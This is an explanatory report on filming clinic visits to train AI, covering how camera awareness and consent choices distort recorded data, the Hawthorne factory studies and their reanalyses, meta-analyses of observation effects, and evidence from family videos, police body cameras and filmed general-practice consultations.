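# Consent and observer effects when clinic visits are video recorded to train AI

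## Why clinic visits are recorded for AI, and how recording could distort them

Researchers and companies have begun to film medical visits so that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can learn from what patients and clinicians say and do. Developers have mostly relied on the notes, diagnoses, prescriptions and test results in patients' electronic records. Recordings add the conversation and what physically happens during the visit. But filming could also distort the data, because people may behave differently when they know a camera is running, and those who do not want to be filmed are missing from the dataset.

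### What the written record leaves out

A clinical note is a clinician's short account of a visit, typed during or after it. *Longitudinal and Multimodal Recording System to Capture Real-World Patient-Clinician Conversations* (Brito, 2026), the protocol for a filming project at the Mayo Clinic, argues that clinicians write notes largely for billing and regulation. The notes therefore contain mostly biological measurements, and little about the patient's circumstances or how the patient and clinician interact.

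Researchers can check this when they have both a note and a recording of the same visit. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, filmed 49 visits at clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and compared each transcript with its note. The notes included fewer than half of the issues that patients brought up themselves. Psychosocial matters, such as trouble affording food, appeared in 92% of notes when the clinician raised them and 45% when the patient did.

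Notes may also record examinations that did not happen. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers accompanied nine emergency physicians and ticked off each step of the physical examination. They confirmed only about half of the body systems that the notes listed as examined and that could be checked. The mismatch was worst where the examination had little to do with the complaint, which suggests automatic text more than neglect. Still, a note is weak evidence that a doctor performed an examination unrelated to the complaint, such as an ear examination for a patient with stomach pain.

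Written notes have no place for some parts of a visit, such as a patient's pause before answering or a doctor's typing while the patient says something important. They also miss skills learned through years of practice that no textbook quite describes, such as a way of pressing on the abdomen. *Observer* (Johnson, Alasaly and colleagues, 2025), the paper on a collection of filmed primary care visits at the University of Pennsylvania, gives such tacit knowledge as one reason for using video, along with non-verbal exchanges and the layout of the room. In Penn Engineering's *New Video Dataset to Advance AI for Health Care* (2025), Johnson says "we need data that shows what happens in the room." Brito plans to extract speaking time, interruptions, pauses, gaze, nods and smiles from the Mayo films. Penn Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medicine* describes a "visitome", a repository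 of visits from which AI might learn to detect early signs of disease, identify good ways of talking to patients and help train clinicians.

### Three uses of a recorded visit

Developers can put the same recording to quite different uses, and an unnatural visit does not spoil them all equally.

One reason to record clinic visits is to help AI summarise them. Ambient scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the clinical note, are "all the rage" in medicine, according to NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026). A summary should match what people said and did, but most scribes work from sound alone and can miss information that nobody reads aloud, such as the details on a pill packet. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026), pharmacists wore camera glasses while acting out medication interviews. The scribe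 recorded the strength and form of a medicine correctly 97% of the time with video, compared with 28% with sound alone.

Recordings can also be used to describe usual care, meaning what patients and clinicians do when nobody is recording or studying them. Researchers could measure how often doctors look at the screen instead of the patient, or how often anyone asks about alcohol and what patients answer. Penn Engineering lists similar questions for Observer, including when laughter occurs in a visit and whether it affects outcomes. Such descriptions are accurate only to the extent that recorded visits resemble unrecorded ones.

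Recordings can also be used to train AI to imitate or grade good care. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes AMIE, a Google system that conducts diagnostic conversations by text. It was trained partly on 98,919 transcripts of in-person visits in the United States, from which it learned to produce dialogue, among other tasks. The transcripts contained less than the visits did, because the team removed marks for laughter and inaudible speech and kept only conversations between doctors and patients. The team also added simulated consultations because it judged that real transcripts were too noisy and covered too narrow a range of illnesses to be enough.

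Grading needs a standard as well as a recording. *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (2025) used experts' rubric scores as the reference for the AI's scores on ten filmed consultations between students and actors playing patients.

### Reactivity and consent selection

In a hypothetical visit, a man in his fifties sees his family doctor about poor sleep and high blood pressure. He finishes a bottle of wine most evenings and would normally say so, because he has known this doctor for years. But today there is a camera on the shelf, and when she asks about alcohol, he answers "now and then". The doctor usually takes his blood pressure once. Today she measures it in both arms, repeats it, looks into his eyes with an ophthalmoscope and listens to his heart for longer than she has in months.

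The patient and the doctor have both shown reactivity, a change in behaviour caused by knowing that someone is observing, recording or measuring. Social desirability, the tendency to act or answer in ways one expects others to approve of, could explain his answer and her thoroughness, though he may also be worrying about an insurer. The history has become worse and the examination better, but listening more carefully to his heart does not tell her about the wine he left out.

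The next patient that morning also drinks too much. She tells the doctor everything, but she declines the recording, so her visit is not in the dataset. Nobody in the visit behaved unusually. Her absence is an example of consent selection, which is the difference between the people and visits that enter a dataset because someone consented and those that stay out because someone refused or nobody asked. Under Brito's protocol, a companion who declines also keeps the visit out, and staff do not invite patients who need an interpreter.

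Both patients' behaviour leaves too few mentions of alcohol in the recordings, and a developer cannot tell from the recordings alone which distortion is responsible. The two distortions need different remedies. The man may become candid again if he gets used to the camera, but the woman would still be missing from the data. Comparing the people who agreed to be recorded with those who refused might reveal that patients like her are missing, but it would not correct the data about the man, who agreed to be recorded.

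The man's visit does surprisingly little harm as training material for summarising, because "drinks occasionally" is a correct summary of what he said and is what a scribe should learn to write. The harm comes later, when a doctor relies on the note. If he kept quiet because of the scribe, the tool has harmed him in a way that no accuracy score will measure. Consent selection does a different kind of damage, because a scribe trained on little frank talk about drinking may summarise it badly.

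Both distortions make the recordings less accurate as a description of usual care. A system that treated them as typical would underestimate patients' drinking and overestimate how often clinicians examine patients thoroughly.

When a system is trained to imitate doctors, the effect of filming can be both useful and harmful. A developer who wants the system to recommend careful examinations may well prefer recordings of the doctor on her best behaviour. But the system would also learn from the same recordings that one mild question about alcohol is enough, because the patient's answer ends the discussion and nothing in the recording shows that it is false. When a system is trained to grade visits, the effect depends largely on what the grade is for. A student examination tests what the student can do under scrutiny, so performing for the examiners is part of the exercise. A grade meant to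 reflect everyday practice would credit this doctor with a routine she does not keep, and if her filmed visits became the standard, colleagues graded on their ordinary visits would look careless by comparison.

### The Hawthorne effect, and what counts as being observed

In research, reactivity is usually called the Hawthorne effect, after studies at a factory near Chicago in the 1920s and 1930s. Writers use the name loosely. Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, use it for a change in behaviour that goes with awareness of observation, which is close to reactivity as defined above. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, deliberately included any effect of research on behaviour that carried the label. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions*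 treats the name as an older term for "research participation effects", which include the effect of signing a consent form. Under that usage, the man with the wine could show a Hawthorne effect from signing the form, even if the camera never recorded him.

The definition that causes the most trouble for this subject comes from Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*. They describe the effect as a change of behaviour that arises from four interacting biases, and the first on their list is selection bias. Under this definition, a comparison between people who consented to a study and people who declined can count as measuring the Hawthorne effect, and two of the fifteen studies they selected for measuring its size made that comparison. But declining keeps a person's behaviour out of the data without changing it. Cox and Fritz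 (2022), in *What is in the toolkit (and what are the tools)?*, a guide to methods for studying talk between doctors and patients, list selection bias and changes in behaviour separately, as does Brito, which is sounder. Because definitions differ, any figure for the Hawthorne effect should be reported with the definition its author used.

Observation is overt when the observed person knows about it and covert when the person does not know at the time. A small camera does not make observation covert. *Lost in transcription* filmed surgical ward rounds with a small camera placed unobtrusively but in plain view, and everyone filmed had agreed to it.

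Researchers can also observe openly and hide only their purpose. Berdahl and colleagues told the emergency physicians that they were studying how doctors take histories and perform examinations, and told them only afterwards that they had been checking the notes. The physicians could still react to being observed, but they had no particular reason to write more honest notes.

The main covert method in clinics is the unannounced standardised patient, a trained actor who visits a clinician as an ordinary patient. Clinicians who have agreed to such visits in advance know that an actor will come, but not which patient it will be. Sometimes they recognise the actor, and that visit is then no longer covert.

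Habituation is the fading of reactivity as people get used to being observed. Cox and Fritz describe how researchers try to speed this up with a "bedding-in period", in which they record consultations and discard them until the clinicians have settled. They also note that reactivity in patients is harder to reduce. This is because a patient may see the camera only twice a year, often when something is wrong, while a doctor may see it twenty times in a day.

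### What makes recording continuous

Recording is continuous when equipment records every visit in a clinic over months by default, meaning that it runs unless someone stops it. Whether the patient has validly agreed is a separate question.

A research camera that stays for a week is different from continuous recording. Staff bring it in, explain it to each patient, collect signatures and take it away again. The doctor knows which sessions will be recorded, may have helped choose them, and can make a special effort for five days. The new datasets are closer to this model than their ambitions suggest. For Observer, a research coordinator set up the cameras before each visit and removed them afterwards, and at first the team worked around the days and times that clinicians preferred. Brito's project runs for longer and follows patients across visits, but its staff still ask before each recording,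 and the protocol states that a camera in every room for every visit is not the long-term aim. An ambient scribe that a doctor leaves on all day is closer to continuous recording, but it usually records only sound, which may or may not be kept to train AI.

Months of recording should give doctors more time to get used to the camera, and few could keep up a special performance for that long, though this is only a reasonable guess. Unlike a researcher's camera, which is removed after the study, a permanent camera belongs to the clinic, and a doctor who suspects that managers will watch the recordings may stay guarded for as long as it is there.

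Recording visits by default would also change which patients and conversations are missing from the data. The data would probably include people who would never have bothered to sign up for a study, but the gaps may shift from whole patients to particular topics. For example, a patient who agreed to recording in January, when they came in with a sore knee, can switch it off in June when the conversation turns to drinking. A clinic that records every visit also has no unrecorded visits for comparison, which makes the distortions harder to measure even as the amount of data grows.

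### The evidence available

No study can film usual care in the strict sense, because filming ends it. Researchers come at the question from several sides instead.

Experiments in workplaces and laboratories can isolate the effect of being watched, because the experimenter decides whom to watch. They can show that awareness changes behaviour, and under which conditions, but the size of a change on a factory floor is a poor guide to its size in a consultation. Comparing consultations with and without a camera addresses the question much more directly, but researchers can only compare what they can measure without film, such as the length of the visit, the prescriptions, answers to a questionnaire afterwards or a covert sound recording. Most of these comparisons therefore leave out gaze.

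The films show people glancing at the lens or joking about it, and researchers can ask participants whether the camera changed what they did. This is evidence that people were aware of the camera, but it can miss changes in their behavior. A patient who has stopped glancing at the camera may still be holding something back, and a patient who misreported their drinking on film has much the same reasons to misreport it on the questionnaire. Herath and colleagues therefore separate participants' self-reports from objective measures such as hand hygiene or the speed of a task.

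Studies that compare clinicians' work with and without a known observer, including those that use unannounced standardised patients (actors posing as patients), can show how much worse clinicians' ordinary work is than their work under observation. These studies cover only the doctor's behaviour. The actors also tend to come as new patients, as Cox and Fritz point out, so the studies that use them provide little evidence about doctors and patients who have known each other for years.

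The main evidence on consent selection is the recruitment log, which records how many people refused, the reasons they gave and, where the rules allow it, their age, sex and type of visit. Surveys and interviews can add what people fear about being recorded. Researchers can learn from a log whether the people who refused were older or sicker than the rest, but not what they told their doctors, so any estimate of how their absence would alter an AI system must rest partly on assumptions about the missing visits.

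## Theories and general experiments on being observed

The original data from the Hawthorne Works, the telephone equipment factory behind the name "Hawthorne effect", give very little support to the textbook account of what happened there. In that account, researchers kept changing the working conditions and output rose each time, even when conditions got worse, because the workers knew that someone was studying them. The evidence for reactivity, the change in people's behavior when they know they are being observed, therefore comes mainly from later experiments, whose estimates of its size differ.

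### The Hawthorne factory studies

Between 1924 and 1933, researchers ran six studies at the Western Electric Company's Hawthorne plant, which employed about 29,000 people in 1927. The earliest asked whether better lighting made people work faster. According to Ergoweb's *Revisiting The Infamous Hawthorne Effect*, an account of later archival research, General Electric gave $50,000 towards this study, hoping to convince sceptical factory managers that they needed more lamps. From November 1924 to April 1927, engineers recorded output as they raised and lowered the artificial light in departments where women wound coils and assembled relays, the switches used in telephone exchanges.

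Two of the best stories about Hawthorne come from this period, and both are doubtful. In 1927 Homer Hibarger, a factory staff member, dimmed the lamps for two women to roughly the level of moonlight. In the official account of the studies, published in 1939, Fritz Roethlisberger and W. J. Dickson wrote that the women kept up their pace. Geoffroy (2019) reviews the test phase by phase in *Is there a Hawthorne effect?* and reports that at the dimmest setting output dropped sharply and the women objected. Roethlisberger and Dickson also describe an electrician who replaced bulbs with identical ones, after which the women commented on the new light. According to Geoffroy, Hibarger admitted in 1956 that nobody had played such a trick.

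The study that made Hawthorne famous began in April 1927 and ran for 270 weeks. Five women assembled relays in a separate room, where a machine counted each relay and an observer took notes. The researchers introduced rest breaks, free snacks, shorter days and Saturday mornings off, then withdrew them all at once in the autumn of 1928. Each worker assembled about 2,400 relays a week at the start of the study and about 2,900 a week while the benefits were withdrawn.

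Other changes weaken this as evidence that attention mattered more than conditions. With the benefits gone, the women were working longer weeks again, and four of the five made fewer relays per hour. Since the third month, their pay had depended on the output of their own small group instead of the whole department. Managers had also replaced two talkative, slow workers with two faster ones. One of the replacements was supporting her family and pressed the others to produce more.

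The researchers then tested the pay system alone, with five other women who stayed in the ordinary department. Output rose by 12.6% under group pay, then fell to 16.4% below its starting level when the old system returned. Geoffroy concludes that money and discipline can explain everything at Hawthorne. Brannigan and Zwerman (2001), in *The Real "Hawthorne Effect"*, object that pay and social relations changed together in the relay room, so nobody can credit the whole increase to pay. They are right, but the same objection applies to crediting the whole increase to observation.

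The last study is less well known and fits the legend worst. From June 1931 an observer sat with fourteen workers who assembled telephone switching equipment, with instructions to be as inconspicuous as possible and never to intervene. Output did not rise, although the workers could have produced 15 to 20% more without much extra effort and would have earned more. They expected management to raise the quota if output rose, so they kept to an informal limit and put pressure on anyone who exceeded it. A doctor who suspects that managers will use recordings to shorten appointments has a similar reason not to show how quickly she can work.

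### What reanalysis found

For decades scholars believed that the lighting data had been lost. The economists Levitt and List traced records to a library in Milwaukee and an archive in Boston. Their working paper, *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2009; published in a journal in 2011), used these records to check the central claim that output jumped whenever the lighting changed.

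Output rose on the first day of each new lighting level. The engineers made all their changes on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so that first day was always a Monday. Output was always very low on Saturdays and rose on Mondays, and Levitt and List found that the rise was the same with or without a lighting change.

They found a similar problem with the claim that output fell when the experiments stopped. Output did fall in the summer of 1925, after the first round ended, but it also fell the following summer in all three rooms, two of which had not been part of the experiment for a year. Production at the plant seems to have been lower in summer regardless of the experiments.

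Some hints of an effect remain. Output was 3 to 4% higher during the experiments than before they began, but this difference vanished when Levitt and List accounted for other month-to-month changes in each room. They also reasoned that workers reacting to the experimenters should respond more to changes in artificial light, which the experimenters controlled, than to changes in daylight. Workers did respond more to artificial light, but a typical change in it moved output by less than 1%. Levitt and List call this evidence weak and the famous descriptions of the data "entirely fictional".

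Izawa, French and Hedge (2011), in *Shining New Light on the Hawthorne Illumination Experiments*, used a different archive, at Cornell University. They found that better lighting was associated with higher output in one part of the first experiment but in none of the attempts to repeat it, and they judged all three lighting experiments "seriously flawed". For example, some lighting levels lasted a day and others 24 days, and the engineers altered the window coverings partway through. Izawa and colleagues also accuse Levitt and List of glossing over critical details, though Ergoweb's reviewer could not work out which ones. Both teams' main conclusion is that the lighting experiments cannot support the popular story about them.

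Jones (1992), in *Was There a Hawthorne Effect?*, had already done the same for the relay room. He compared each woman's hourly output in the week before a change in conditions with her output during and after it. One woman averaged 70.3 relays an hour in the week before a major change and 69.6 in the week of the change, and the other women's output changed about as little. He then built statistical models that allowed for rest breaks, illness, poor raw materials and heat waves, and still found "slender or no evidence" of an effect. John French, who named the Hawthorne effect in the 1950s, had written that careful studies of the relay room demonstrated it, but Jones points out that French gave no reference for them.

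Jones could test whether output rose after each change, but not whether five years of constant observation had raised output overall, because there was no comparable room without an observer. A camera that runs in every visit is much more like that constant observation than like a change in lighting. The reanalyses therefore refute the textbook story but provide almost no evidence about the effects of continuous recording.

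### How being observed could change behaviour

The name "Hawthorne effect" does not explain why observation might change behaviour. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which have different implications for filmed consultations. These implications are mostly inferred, because hardly any of the studies set out to test a mechanism.

The most common explanation is social desirability, the wish to be seen favourably. It predicts that people who are being filmed will act more in ways that others approve of. A doctor should be more likely to explain side effects and to ask permission before examining a patient, and a patient should be more likely to say that he takes his tablets every day. Behaviour that nobody judges, such as which hand the doctor writes with, should stay the same. Patients want their doctor's approval even without a camera, so the extra distortion from filming may be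 small. It should fade only to the extent that people stop thinking about who might watch. A patient who worries that an insurer might see the recordings has as much reason to understate his drinking in the tenth as in the first.

People may also guess what the researcher wants and try to provide it, which psychologists discuss as "demand characteristics". How their behaviour changes depends on what they guess. If the information sheet mentions communication, the doctor may ask more open questions. If she has heard that an AI system will learn from the video, she may describe aloud what she feels as she presses on the abdomen. A developer would welcome this, but she would not normally do it. Getting used to the camera would not remove this effect, because it comes from what people believe about the project. A vaguer information sheet might remove it, but consent would then be less informed.

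There is little evidence on how guessing a study's purpose affects participants' behaviour outside laboratories. In *The effects of demand characteristics on research participant behaviours in non-laboratory settings*, McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton (2012) found only seven studies, one of them an experiment, and considered the designs poor. A study of ten paediatricians, described in McCambridge and colleagues' 2014 review of the Hawthorne effect, suggests that guessing does not fully explain why people behave differently when observed. The doctors had agreed to a study of communication and did not know that the researchers were interested in antibiotics. They prescribed antibiotics inappropriately in 46% of viral cases when nobody was observing, and in 17% when researchers taped the visits and handed out questionnaires. Perhaps they were being more careful in general, or explained the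 illness more fully because they thought the study was about communication and so met less pressure to prescribe.

Observation can also make people pay attention to themselves. *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors*, the protocol for a trial of cameras on inspectors' uniforms, lists self-awareness among the ways a camera might influence both the wearer and the person in front of it. People who are thinking about themselves will probably act more in line with their own standards, which may differ from the audience's. For example, a doctor who prides herself on being quick might become quicker. People also notice habits that normally need no thought, such as interrupting or talking with their hands, and conversation may become stiff. Self-awareness will probably be among the first effects to fade, because a consultation demands attention, but it could return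 whenever something reminds people of the camera, such as a coordinator coming in to change the battery.

Novelty is a simpler explanation. People glance at an unfamiliar object in the room and joke about it, and for a while they may put more energy into whatever they are doing. There is no particular reason to expect their behaviour to become better or worse, and the change should disappear as they get used to the equipment. Doctors see the camera far more often than patients do, so they should get used to it much sooner.

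The special attention that participants receive may affect their behavior separately from the novelty of the equipment. Research staff visit, explain the project, thank people and take an interest in their work, and participants may respond by making more effort in general. If so, the effect depends more on the staff than on the camera. It should be strongest in a short research project and weak in a clinic where the equipment has been on the wall for a year and nobody comes to ask about it.

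Education researchers have tested the effects of attention and novelty more often than anyone else. In trials of a new teaching method, they sometimes give one comparison group extra attention or an unrelated new activity and leave another group alone. *Hawthorne Control Procedures in Educational Experiments* (Adair, Sharpe and Huynh, 1989) combined 38 such comparisons. The groups that received only the attention or activity differed from the untouched groups by an average of 0.01 standard deviations, with a range of uncertainty from −0.07 to 0.08. The teaching methods had an average effect of 0.20. This is fairly good evidence that attention and novelty have little effect in schools. However, many of the participants were children, and some researchers think children are less susceptible to them than adults.

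The mechanisms can operate together, and the best way to tell them apart is to follow the same people over time. Novelty and self-awareness should wear off, while the fear of disapproval may not. In one study in McCambridge and colleagues' review, patients reported care that was 13% better when researchers sat in on consultations, but the improvement was gone after ten to fifteen consultations. The clinicians may have got used to the observers or found the extra effort too tiring to keep up. They had been observed repeatedly by then, whereas each of the first ten patients had met the observer only once.

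### How large the effect is on average

Two reviews have each combined studies of the Hawthorne effect into a single odds ratio. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If doctors ask about smoking in half of their visits, the odds are 1. An odds ratio of 1.17 would raise the odds to 1.17, which means asking in 54% of visits. An odds ratio of 1.41 would raise the figure to 58.5% of visits, and 1.04 would raise it to 51%.

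The same odds ratio produces a smaller change, in percentage points, when a behaviour is very rare or very common. With an odds ratio of 1.41, something doctors do in 10% of visits would rise to 13.5%, and something they do in 90% of visits would rise to just under 93%.

McCambridge and colleagues found 19 studies designed specifically to detect a Hawthorne effect, all but one in health research. Twelve gave at least some statistically significant evidence of an effect. Fourteen had yes-or-no outcomes, which the team could combine. Berkhout and colleagues combined 15 later studies of primary care, outpatient clinics and healthy people. Their definition of the effect includes selection bias.

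| Review | Studies combined | Number | Odds ratio (95% interval) | 50% would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCambridge and colleagues | All | 14 | 1.17 (1.06–1.30) | 53.9% |
| | Being observed or studied | 8 | 1.21 (1.03–1.41) | 54.8% |
| | Answering questions | 6 | 1.07 (1.00–1.15) | 51.7% |
| | Randomised trials | 5 | 1.06 (0.98–1.14) | 51.5% |
| Berkhout and colleagues | All | 15 | 1.41 (1.13–1.75) | 58.5% |
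| | Observational studies | 5 | 1.80 (1.22–2.66) | 64.3% |
| | Randomised trials | 6 | 1.08 (0.98–1.19) | 51.9% |
| | Better-quality evidence | 8 | 1.04 (0.99–1.09) | 51.0% |
| | Low-quality evidence | 7 | 1.79 (1.27–2.50) | 64.2% |

The table leaves out one result from McCambridge and colleagues' review, an odds ratio of 1.29 for four observational studies. The printed interval, 1.06 to 1.30, is almost certainly a misprint. It matches the interval for all 14 studies, and this method cannot produce an estimate so close to the interval's upper limit.

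In both reviews the effect nearly disappears in randomised trials, and Berkhout and colleagues conclude that good study design can greatly reduce it. That may be partly true. Three of their fifteen studies measured people when they enrolled in a trial and again shortly afterwards, before any treatment. People tend to join a sleep study when they are sleeping unusually badly, and many would sleep better a few weeks later even if nobody were studying them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and researchers using a careless design can mistake it for a response to being studied.

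Most of the randomised trials in McCambridge and colleagues' review tested whether filling in a questionnaire changed what people did later, such as how much students drank or whether patients took up a screening test. None put an observer or a recorder in a room with a health professional. All six observational studies, by contrast, involved health workers who were being watched or recorded, or who had been told about a study of their work. The small estimates therefore come largely from mild forms of research participation, while the large ones come from studies of real observation that used less reliable methods. Neither 1.04 nor 1.80 is an estimate of the effect of a camera.

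Berkhout and colleagues began their review after an unexpected result in their own trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination in the waiting rooms of French family doctors. The material made no difference, but vaccination rose by about 3% in both groups while it fell by 2.4% across the district. They first suspected a Hawthorne effect. After completing the review, they concluded that this effect had been minimal, because the doctors had done little more than sign a form, and that the doctors who signed were probably those who already believed in vaccination. Such consent selection would not fully explain the rise, since doctors who believed in vaccination would presumably have had high rates the year before as well.

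### Why the average is a poor guide

In both reviews, results vary from study to study far more than chance would produce. I², the share of this variation that chance cannot account for, was 93% for McCambridge and colleagues' 14 studies and 97% for Berkhout and colleagues' 15.

Two of the observational studies had such different results that an average would describe neither group. In one, the paediatricians cut their inappropriate prescribing from 46% to 17%, which is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 4. In the other, obstetricians who knew that researchers were checking their work estimated babies' weight before birth to within 10% of the true weight in 68.5% of cases, compared with 67.9% before the study.

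This difference makes sense because a paediatrician can decide not to prescribe an antibiotic, but an obstetrician cannot get better at estimating a baby's weight just by wanting to. If this holds generally, filming should change what doctors choose to do, such as whether they ask about alcohol or listen to the heart, much more than how well they do things that depend on skill, such as detecting a murmur. McCambridge and colleagues, who conclude that "there is no single Hawthorne effect", draw a similar lesson from the observational studies. They suggest that the size of any effect probably depends very much on exactly what the clinicians are doing.

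An average also hides differences between people. Berkhout and colleagues found reports of stronger reactions among people with anxiety or depression, and among patients in primary care compared with more passive patients in hospital. The average also hides whether a behaviour increased or decreased. Some studies measured behaviour that was expected to increase and others measured behaviour that was expected to decrease, so Berkhout and colleagues adjusted the results to point the same way before combining them. An odds ratio of 1.41 therefore means that people moved in the expected direction, but a developer cannot tell from it whether a recorded visit contains too much or too little of a behaviour.

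For these reasons, neither review's average is suitable for correcting a dataset of recorded visits. Each behaviour needs its own estimate, preferably from a comparison in which people were observed by camera. Herath and colleagues' 2026 review is specifically about cameras, and some experiments outside medicine come close to the situation in a clinic.

### Families on video

Psychologists and nurses often film parents talking with their children. These conversations resemble a consultation in some ways, because two people who know each other discuss something personal and one has more power than the other. In one study, a programme meant to help parents and children handle conflict produced no improvement in the filmed discussions of 34 participants. In *Analysis of Participant Reactivity in Dyads Performing a Videotaped Conflict-Management Task*, Semeniuk and Riesch (2011) wondered whether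 the families had been too self-conscious on camera to behave naturally.

They interviewed five mothers and their 13-year-old children from another study that used the same procedure. On six home visits over three years, each pair had picked a subject they regularly argued about and tried to settle it on camera. Mother and child answered the questions separately, so that neither could influence the other's answers.

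Four of the five pairs said that being filmed felt natural or came to feel natural. One mother described the first one or two conversations as "fairly unnatural" but thought they later tended to forget the camera. One of the children remembered being nervous the first time, not knowing what to say and finishing early. These accounts fit explanations based on self-awareness and novelty, both of which should fade. They also give some reason to think patients could get used to being filmed, because most of these families did so despite seeing the camera only about twice a year.

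The fifth pair disagreed. The mother said that in a real argument she would be more emotional and less controlled, and her child said separately that the discussion "didn't get heated like it would if it wasn't being videotaped". The child also mentioned that other people could watch the recording. After six sessions, this pair was still holding back anger. Similarly, a patient in a recorded consultation might decide not to tell the doctor that they disagree or are upset about a missed diagnosis.

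Five pairs is a very small sample, and all of them had stayed in the study to the end. The children had also grown older between the first and last films, and one gave that as the main reason talking had become easier. Above all, Semeniuk and Riesch asked people how they had felt and had no unfilmed arguments for comparison.

### Police body cameras

Police forces have run much larger experiments with body cameras, which officers in many places wear to record their encounters with the public as part of the job. Of the kinds of recording that researchers have tested with random assignment, this is the closest to continuous recording at work. It also introduces deterrence, meaning that people behave better because the recording could be used against them. Deterrence matters less in a typical research project. It should last as long as people believe someone may check the footage, even after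 they get used to the camera.

Early results suggested that cameras had a large effect. In Rialto, California, in 2012, researchers randomly chose which police shifts would have cameras, out of 988 shifts over a year. Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations* reports that shifts with cameras had half as many incidents in which officers used force.

*Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2017) reports on a randomised trial that scientists in the Washington, DC, government ran with the Metropolitan Police Department. Officers with cameras used force and received complaints at about the same rates as officers without them. The differences were not statistically significant on any measure, and the researchers advised other cities to "recalibrate" their expectations of large changes in behaviour.

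The trial could have missed an effect for several reasons. Association for Psychological Science's *DC Government Study Finds Body-Worn Cameras Have No Effect* mentions that officers without cameras may have behaved differently because colleagues with cameras were nearby, which would make the two groups look alike. The trial also relied on administrative records, which leave out unreported incidents. Finally, it measured force and complaints, which are a narrow part of police work. An officer might speak more politely or explain more on camera without any change in how often the department records the use of force.

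Reviews of the wider research have not settled whether body-worn cameras change behavior. *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, a 2020 systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, combined many studies and found that complaints against officers fell by 16.6% (with an interval from 30.0% to 0.7%), although people could have complained less often about the same conduct. The use of force fell by 6.8%, but the interval ran from a fall of 19.5% to a rise of 7.9%, so the cameras may have had no effect on it. Arrests and assaults on officers did not clearly change. Results varied widely between studies.

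*What evidence supports the use of Body Worn Cameras*, a review for psychiatric wards that covered 52 studies across public services, contains the same contradictions. In one police study, use of force fell by 61.4% and complaints by 91.3%, while another found no significant change in force. A trial with staff at English railway stations found that the odds of being assaulted were 47% lower for staff who wore cameras. The cameras there seem to have influenced members of the public, who were filmed for perhaps a minute or two, more than cameras influence police officers in many of the trials. In its October 2025 review of ways to reduce police use of force, AIR (2025) still described the findings of earlier reviews as mixed.

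One pattern in the Campbell review could help to explain the disagreement. Cameras may be more likely to reduce the use of force where departments give officers little freedom to decide when to record. This evidence is only suggestive, because the departments differ in other ways too, but it is consistent with deterrence, since officers have less to fear from a camera they can leave off. Doctors and patients who can pause a recording have the same freedom, for good reasons. Their recordings may show less change in behaviour than compulsory ones would, partly because the moments they would have handled differently on camera are missing.

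The police trials make it hard to believe that a camera always transforms behaviour at work, but they do not rule out a large effect on consultations. Police officers already answer to supervisors, courts and bystanders with phones, so one more record may add little, whereas a doctor and a patient are normally alone. The suspected spillover in Washington would also be a problem in a clinic. If a doctor becomes more careful on camera and stays careful when it is off, a comparison of her recorded and unrecorded visits will find no difference, even though recording has changed both.

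## Consultations compared with and without a camera

Researchers who compared filmed consultations with unfilmed ones mostly found no significant difference. These results are weak evidence that a camera changes nothing, though others now cite them for that claim. Most of the comparisons were small, and in the best-known one the camera was also in the room during the unfilmed consultations.

### Four doctors and a month of filming

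The study usually cited is a British one by Pringle and Stewart-Evans (1990), and the Penn team behind Observer also relies on it. Four general practitioners, two of whom had no experience of filming, had an unobtrusive camera in their consulting rooms for a month. The researchers picked surgeries (clinic sessions) at random and recorded five after telling the doctor and five without telling them.

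They then coded the films with TIMER, a tool that sorts what happens in a consultation into physical, verbal and secondary activities, and compared the share of time spent on each of 27 activities. Of these, only the share spent exploring the patient's own ideas differed significantly when doctors knew they were being filmed. The length of the consultation and the number of problems covered did not differ significantly.

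"Significantly" here means at the 5% level. If filming had no effect, each comparison would still have a 5% chance of showing a significant difference, so 27 comparisons should produce about 1.35 false positives on average (27 × 0.05). If the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 75%. One significant difference is therefore about what would be expected by chance.

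The researchers also looked separately at the first four consultations of each surgery, when a doctor should be most conscious of the camera. They again found one difference, this time in the preparation of the patient. When they compared the start of the month with the end, 4 of 108 comparisons were significant in the surgeries that doctors knew about and 4 of 108 in the others. Chance would produce about 5.4 in each set of 108, and the differences had no consistent direction.

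This looks reassuring so far, but the one activity that differed in the main analysis was asking patients what they think is wrong. Teachers of communication encourage this question, so social desirability should affect it first. One result in 27 is not enough to tell a real change from luck, and a new study would have to name this activity in advance to settle the question.

The bigger problem is that the doctors could see the camera even in the surgeries that the researchers recorded without telling them. They had also joined a study about filming, so they had good reason to suspect that it was on. A doctor who is on her best behaviour whenever a camera is in view would act much the same in both sets of surgeries. The study therefore cannot show how doctors would divide their time in a room with no camera. It does suggest that reminding them about a camera makes little difference to how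 they divide their time, which is useful for a clinic where the equipment is always on the wall.

The comparison also concerned only the doctors' awareness of the camera. If patients knew about it in both kinds of surgery, anything they withheld because of it would be missing from both sets of films.

Shares of time are also a crude measure. Asking how much a patient drinks takes about four seconds, which is less than 1% of a ten-minute consultation. A doctor could ask every patient when the camera is on and none when it is off, and the time shares would hardly change. Nor do time shares measure how well the doctor asked or whether she prescribed the right drug.

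### From "no significant difference" to "no effect"

Five years later, Campbell, Sullivan and Murray (1995), in *Videotaping of general practice consultations*, wrote as settled fact that a video camera "does not alter doctors' behaviour". It is a common mistake to treat a non-significant result as showing no effect. Such a result means only that the observed difference would not be surprising if filming had no effect. The data are also compatible with a range of real effects, which can be very wide in a small study.

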